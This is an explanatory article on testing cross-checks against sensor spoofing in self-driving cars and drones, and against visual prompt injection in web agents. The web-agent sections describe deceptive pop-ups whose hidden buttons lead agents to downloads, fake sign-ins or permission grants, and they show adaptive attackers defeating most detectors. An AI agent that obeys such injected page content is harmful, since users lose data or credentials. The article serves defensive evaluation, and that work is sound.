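Caution has a downside even when no one is attacking the agent. In simulations for *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer that could overrule a learned driving system reduced collisions by 95%, but it also made the car drive more conservatively, which increased passive behaviour by 29.5%. The layer corrected bad driving plans rather than falsified sensor data, so these figures don't measure how often a cross-check would slow a car.

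### The dispute over how many sensors a car needs

Tesla, which began removing radar from its cars in 2021, argues that extra sensors create conflicts that make driving more dangerous. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote, "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (quoted in Electrek, 2025). He also wrote that "sensor ambiguity causes increased, not decreased, risk" (quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*). In February 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that cameras already provide enough information, Finviz reports.

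CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) describes a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained why its robotaxis use cameras, radar and LiDAR. He said that with weak sensing, safety improves at first but then "flattens out way too early", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Having several kinds of sensor also helps if, say, a leaf covers a camera. But Dolgov's main point was that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because they provide different information and together give a much better view than any one of them.

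Mobileye wants its sensor systems to back each other up. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and LiDAR alone, and the company plans to combine the two systems. Mobileye argues that merging all the sensors into one model of the surroundings doesn't provide redundancy, because the car then relies on all of them together. This difference is important for cross-checking, since two complete and separate views of the road are easier to compare.

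Whether Musk's claim is true depends on how accurate the sensors are. Suppose the camera system makes a wrong braking decision 0.01% of the time and the radar and LiDAR systems each do so 3% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.09% of the time, nine times as often as the camera alone. If each system is wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong about 33 times less often than the camera. A system could also give the less accurate sensors less weight, so even the first case doesn't prove that removing them is best.

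Crash records don't settle the question yet. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car, and contrasts this with Waymo's record, but the companies differ in much more than their sensors. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's system can't be compared statistically with another because comparable safety metrics are lacking. Musk also said that conflicting sensors kept Waymo off highways. Waymo has since begun driving on highways, which disproves that claim but not the broader claim about risk.

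A better test would run the same driving software with and without radar and LiDAR, retrained for each set of sensors, on the same roads and in the same weather, and count both crashes and needless braking. Records of real disagreements between sensors would also help if investigators could establish afterwards which sensor was right. However, this evidence would mostly concern ordinary errors. The test would also have to include attacks, because removing radar and LiDAR ends the disagreements between sensors but also removes evidence that could expose a manipulated camera image.

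### Keeping a vehicle safe after an alarm

Researchers have built recovery methods for drones and ground robots that replace false sensor data with predictions. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues' system, DeLorean, works in four steps:

1. While there is no alarm, it records the vehicle's position, speed and orientation. The recording window lasts 15 to 18.5 seconds, long enough for the detector to catch the slow GPS attacks in the researchers' tests.
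2. After an alarm, it looks for unusually large changes across the last four measurements to identify the false sensors.
3. It replaces only those sensors with estimates calculated from the recorded data and a model of the vehicle's motion.
4. A recovery controller steers with these estimates and the remaining sensors.

The researchers compared DeLorean with three earlier methods in simulation. LQR-O discards all sensors after an alarm, PID-Piper uses a learned model to correct the vehicle's commands, and SSR replaces sensor readings with a model's predictions. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination.

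| Types of sensor attacked, out of five | DeLorean | LQR-O | PID-Piper | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| Two | 100% | 84% | 20% | 20% |
| Three | 100% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Four | 88% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Five | 82% | 82% | 0% | 0% |

Fawzi and colleagues' half-of-sensors limit applies when a defender must recover an unknown state exactly from the sensor readings. DeLorean's success with three false sensor types doesn't contradict that limit, because DeLorean starts with data recorded before the alarm and only has to finish close to its destination. Its predictions from that data become less accurate with time, so they can't replace the sensors indefinitely.

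On a real drone, Dash and colleagues falsified the GPS and accelerometer data for 25 seconds during takeoff and 20 seconds around landing. DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed it at its destination. In a similar flight, a drone using LQR-O climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed 15 metres from the target. Across four real vehicles, DeLorean completed 92.5% of missions, with no crashes. The researchers simulated the attacks by changing the sensor data in software, and the route had no obstacles.

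Identifying the false sensors also limits the harm from false alarms. In 20 simulated flights in moderate wind without an attack, DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in 5%, compared with 15% to 20% for three simpler diagnosis methods, a difference of only two or three flights.

Obstacles make recovery much harder. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trained a controller to follow the mission's rules during an attack, including limits on altitude and distance from obstacles. In simulated missions of one to five minutes, it reached the destination without a collision in 92% of cases when the attack was obvious and 90% when it was stealthy. DeLorean succeeded in about 46% and 43% of cases in the same tests, far below its results in earlier tests, but these tests included obstacles and required the vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10. SpecGuard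 was tested against attacks on only one sensor at a time, so its results don't show how it would cope with attacks on several sensors at once.

The researchers also tested SpecGuard on a real drone and a real ground robot, with 20 missions on each. The missions lasted one to three minutes, and the success rate was 90% for the drone and 100% for the ground robot. The attacks were often much shorter than the missions. In the two real missions the researchers describe in detail, SpecGuard controlled the vehicle through about 10 seconds of attack.

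A trusted outside reference can extend the protection. In simulations for *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, some drones had such a reference and helped the others correct their positions. During a 400-second attack, this correction kept the position error to about half a metre, while the false satellite positions drifted by up to 3.6 metres. In a separate test, the error after correction was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the inputs were corrupted and 2.27 metres when half were.

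## Testing a cross-check and judging its reported results

A claim that a check stopped 99% of attacks means little until the reader knows what the attacker could do and how the check treated honest inputs. Four questions, asked in this order, settle most of it:

1. Which channels did the attacker in the test control? If the attacker controlled only one, the result says nothing about joint corruption.
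2. Did the attacker know about the check? WaveGuard's simple alterations to sound fell from near-perfect detection to guessing once the attacker did.
3. Did the researchers test honest disagreement? If the honest inputs were all clean and consistent, the false alarm rate will probably be higher in use.
4. Was the harm a wrong detection or a wrong action? A car can misdetect an object for a tenth of a second and drive on safely, and an agent can click on a bad link without giving anything away.

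The order of the questions matters because an unsatisfactory answer to an early one can make the later figures irrelevant. For example, a low false alarm rate is not reassuring if the test never included the attack the designer fears.

The click check in *Visual Confused Deputy* judges one action at a time, so even if it works well, it may miss harmful sequences of individually harmless actions. The paper lists these sequences as future work.

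### Web-agent defences before and after the attacker adapts

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence changes the defence's results. They took pages from ten real websites and added a pop-up to each. The pop-ups looked like ordinary tests that the visitor is human, sign-in requests, or offers of notifications or a browser extension. The button led to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a request for permission. The button's destination was in the page's code but not on the screen.

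Two agents were each tested on 180 pages, one for every combination of six pop-ups, three destinations and ten websites. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The screenshot agent saw only the screen and clicked by position, while the browser agent also received a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields.

The attacker controlled the pop-up and the page it led to, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence. In the fixed attack, every defence faced the same pages. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew how the defence worked, but not its weights, and could try up to ten versions of each page. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the fake form or granted the permission before the defence raised an alarm. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate over 540 runs.

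| Defence | How it works | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| WARD-0.8B | Classifies the page from the task, screenshot and code | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD-2B | Larger version of the same model | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Measures the screenshot's complexity and looks for text that urges action | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
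| Embedding-I | Classifies the screenshot's embedding | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Embedding-T | Classifies the page text's embedding | 89.3% | 94.3% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| LLaVA prompt | Asks another model whether the page contains an attack | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| DeAction | Checks whether each action fits the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| VPI-Bench prompt | Adds a warning to the agent's instructions | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
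| Pop-ups prompt | Adds a different warning | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| WASP prompt | Adds a different warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| In-Context Defense | Gives the agent four examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Most of the defences barely reduced the fixed attack's success rate. Across all the defences, that rate averaged 81% for the browser agent and 78% for the screenshot agent. After the attacker adapted, the average rose to 92% for both agents, about the same as the fixed attack's rate with no defence.

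SnapGuard's performance fell the most. Nearly all its alarms had come from the complexity measurement, and plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots had pushed many pages below the threshold. Its early success therefore depended partly on how the test pages happened to look. A reader who saw only the fixed results would have ranked it far above the other defences.

Not all of the increase came from evading defences. Embedding-I raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so there was nothing to evade, yet the attack's success rate against the browser agent rose from 89.3% to 95.6%. The attacker had probably found notices that the agent was more likely to obey. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the adapted pages on the same agent without a defence.

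The adapted pages also worked on two other models, Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B, without being adapted again, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. These figures cover only pages that had already worked against Qwen in at least two of three runs, but they show that an attacker may be able to prepare an attack without access to the target agent.

The defences varied widely in how often they interrupted ordinary tasks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran each defence three times on a normal page and three times on a page with a cookie notice from each of the ten websites. The detectors raised no alarms. DeAction, which protected the browser agent best, raised one in 43 of 60 runs with that agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. In practice the interruptions might be brief, because DeAction is designed to give the agent feedback and let it try again, whereas in this test a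 block ended the run. The prompt-based defences never raise alarms, so this test can't show whether they make an agent refuse legitimate requests.

The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on the benchmark's attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the fixed attacks, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 77% with the browser agent, up from 1.1% with each. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the retraining.

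Recording how far each attack got helped to show whether it failed because of the defence or because the agent couldn't complete it. Without a defence, the browser agent always reached the attacker's fake form or permission page, but in 16% of those runs it did nothing harmful there. The difference was larger on VPI-Bench, an older set of pop-ups that state their malicious request openly. The undefended browser agent tried to obey in 98.8% of runs but finished the job in only 35.1%. It uploaded a file in 59 of 63 runs when that was the whole request, but succeeded in only 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit something. A more capable agent might be less safe on these pages because it could finish the malicious task.

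None of these defences explicitly compares the screenshot with the page's code, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a cross-check would work. WARD comes closest because it is designed to read both. A comparison might not have helped much, because even a legitimate button's destination normally appears only in the code. A check would have to compare the destination with a list of trusted sites instead.

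The results also come from small models. Larger agents may resist better, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the BrowseSafe++ tests. But ten versions per page is a small number, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues warn that their success rates aren't upper limits.

### What zero failures shows

A check that fails in none of *n* trials may still fail sometimes. The Wilson 95% upper limit gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. It is the rate *p* at which the observed result, zero, lies 1.96 standard errors below *p*:

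*p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).

The gate that Zhang, Zheng and Yang built for computer-using agents let through 0 of 140 unsafe actions. The upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is therefore 3.84/143.84, or 2.7%. If the true miss rate were 2.7%, a test of this size would still produce no misses about 2% of the time. With no misses in 30 trials, the limit is 11%, and getting it below 0.1% requires more than 3,800 trials without a miss.

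Whether 2.7% is low enough depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt independently had a 2.7% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 26 attempts.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue in tests on AI systems. Zhang, Zheng and Yang report 0 successes in 1,700 attacks on their verifiers, which gives a limit of about 0.2%. But the attacks came from 17 categories with 100 in each, and every verifier accepted either all the attacks in a category or none of them. Further attacks in the same category therefore added almost no information after the first. If each category counts as one trial, the limit is 18%.

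The paper also gives limits for single categories. For 0 of 100, it reports 2.6%, which matches a one-sided limit, where the whole 5% chance of error is on the high side. The two-sided formula above gives 3.7%. To be 95% confident about all 17 categories at once, the researchers raise their limit to 7.0%. All these figures are defensible, but a reader comparing two papers should check that both used the same kind of limit.

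The same problem affects false-alarm rates. The detectors in the web-agent benchmark raised no false alarms in 60 runs on ordinary pages, which gives an upper confidence limit of 6% on the false-alarm rate. But those runs used only 20 different pages, and if each page counts as one independent trial, the limit rises to 16%.

A confidence limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and it can badly mislead readers about others. In tests of WARD-2B on VPI-Bench's openly malicious pop-ups, the browser agent followed the attacker's instructions in 0 of 171 runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.2%. With the same agent and detector, the fixed attack succeeded 87% of the time on the new benchmark's innocent-looking pop-ups. The 2.2% limit was calculated correctly, but for a different population of attacks. More trials on VPI-Bench would have lowered the limit without making it apply to the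 innocent-looking pop-ups.

Unlike natural disturbances such as weather, attackers look for inputs that the test didn't cover. Adding a new kind of attack to a test is therefore usually more useful than repeating an old one, and letting an outside team search for failures is more useful still.

### Two reviews of the evidence on vehicles

In their review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues identified several reasons why fooling one component of a vehicle may not cause physical harm:

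- The error may not last. An earlier experiment on software that predicts other vehicles' movements found that keeping a prediction wrong for six frames was much harder than making it wrong in one.
- The real system may differ from the test system. Baidu Apollo uses the kind of neural predictor that researchers had fooled only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also doesn't predict the movement of stationary objects, which casts doubt on an attack that needs the car to expect a parked vehicle to move.
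- The situation may not be dangerous. Late detection of another car causes a collision only at certain relative speeds, and misreading most road signs has less obvious consequences than missing a stop sign.

An attack that fools an object detector in 90% of frames doesn't necessarily cause a crash in 90% of drives. Measuring its effect on driving requires a test with the complete driving software, a moving vehicle and a record of what the vehicle did. A cross-check's miss rate can also overstate the danger, since some of the manipulations it misses would have had no effect on the car.

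But later processing can also make an error worse, so a small error in a component test isn't necessarily harmless. In one demonstration on recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

The review's analysis rests largely on expert judgement. Two specialists mapped the path of each attack and settled their differences by discussion. Fifteen outside specialists mostly agreed with the maps they reviewed, but each reviewed a paper they had written or knew well. The review also assumes that a car has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so its conclusions may not hold for cars in which one network handles most of these tasks.

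Of the 48 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 7 studied systems that fuse several sensors, and in some of those the attack falsified just one sensor. Only 15 included real-world tests, and fewer still covered varied weather. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recordings, often the driving dataset KITTI.

This matters most for claims about defences. After showing that they can fool a camera or a LiDAR, researchers often recommend adding more sensors. Khan and colleagues count 16 papers with defences aimed at multi-sensor threats. They also report that researchers often gave no evidence that the fusion they recommended could handle the attack they had demonstrated, so those recommendations are still untested hypotheses.

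Researchers can simulate an attack by editing recorded sensor data, but the edited data may be easier to recognise than a real attack because it has the wrong noise or unnaturally exact positions. A check that catches 95% of edited recordings might be detecting signs of editing that a real attack would lack. The check could also perform better on the road than on recordings, because a real attacker has to keep a signal aimed at a moving car. Only a physical test can show which effect is larger.

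The lack of such tests has practical causes. Attacking several sensors together requires expensive equipment and precise timing, manufacturers rarely let academics examine their fusion software, and common driving simulators don't model attacks realistically. Khan and colleagues also blame a widespread assumption that redundancy alone makes a system secure. They chose papers for their review mainly for the attacks described, so it isn't a complete count of tested defences, and manufacturers may have unpublished results. Still, a lack of published attacks on a fused system isn't evidence that it resists them.

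### The questions applied to one published check

The gate by Zhang, Zheng and Yang is a useful example because they report more of the necessary details than most.

| Question | Published evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which channels did the attacker control? | Page content, including some attacks on two channels at once, but not the user's instruction, the browser's origin report or the allowlist | Good for hostile pages; no evidence for a compromised browser |
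| Did the attacker know the check? | In a 200-task simulation, the attacker saw each refusal and could change approach up to five times; no unsafe action got through, with an upper limit of 2.5% | Encouraging, but the simulated attacker had a limited set of strategies |
| Did the researchers test honest disagreement? | All 60 harmless tasks succeeded in the main test and 30 of 35 in a browser; without text recognition or the accessibility tree, success fell to 67% in a separate test | Partly; real sites with missing labels could cause many interruptions |
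| Was the harm a wrong action? | Yes; the researchers counted unsafe actions that the gate allowed | Stronger than a detection score, but not a test of long tasks on live websites |
| How much do the zeros prove? | 0 of 140 in the main test and 0 of 85 in the browser, for limits of 2.7% and 4.3% | Only for similar attacks, all written by the gate's designers |

The simulation of repeated attempts is informative because the same attacker succeeded 47% of the time against an agent with no gate, so the attacks could do harm. If the agent without a gate had also stayed safe, the test would not have shown that the gate made a difference.

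The evidence is weakest on new attacks against the verifiers themselves. Zhang, Zheng and Yang acknowledge that they haven't established robustness against these, and 15% of attacks got past the gate before they repaired the verifiers. They found those flaws in their own search, and another team might find more. On this evidence, a designer could reasonably use the gate to reduce the risk from hostile web pages, while still asking the user to confirm any payment. To justify removing that confirmation, the designer would need results from a test like the web-agent benchmark, in which outsiders know how the gate works, write their own attacks and revise them after each refusal.
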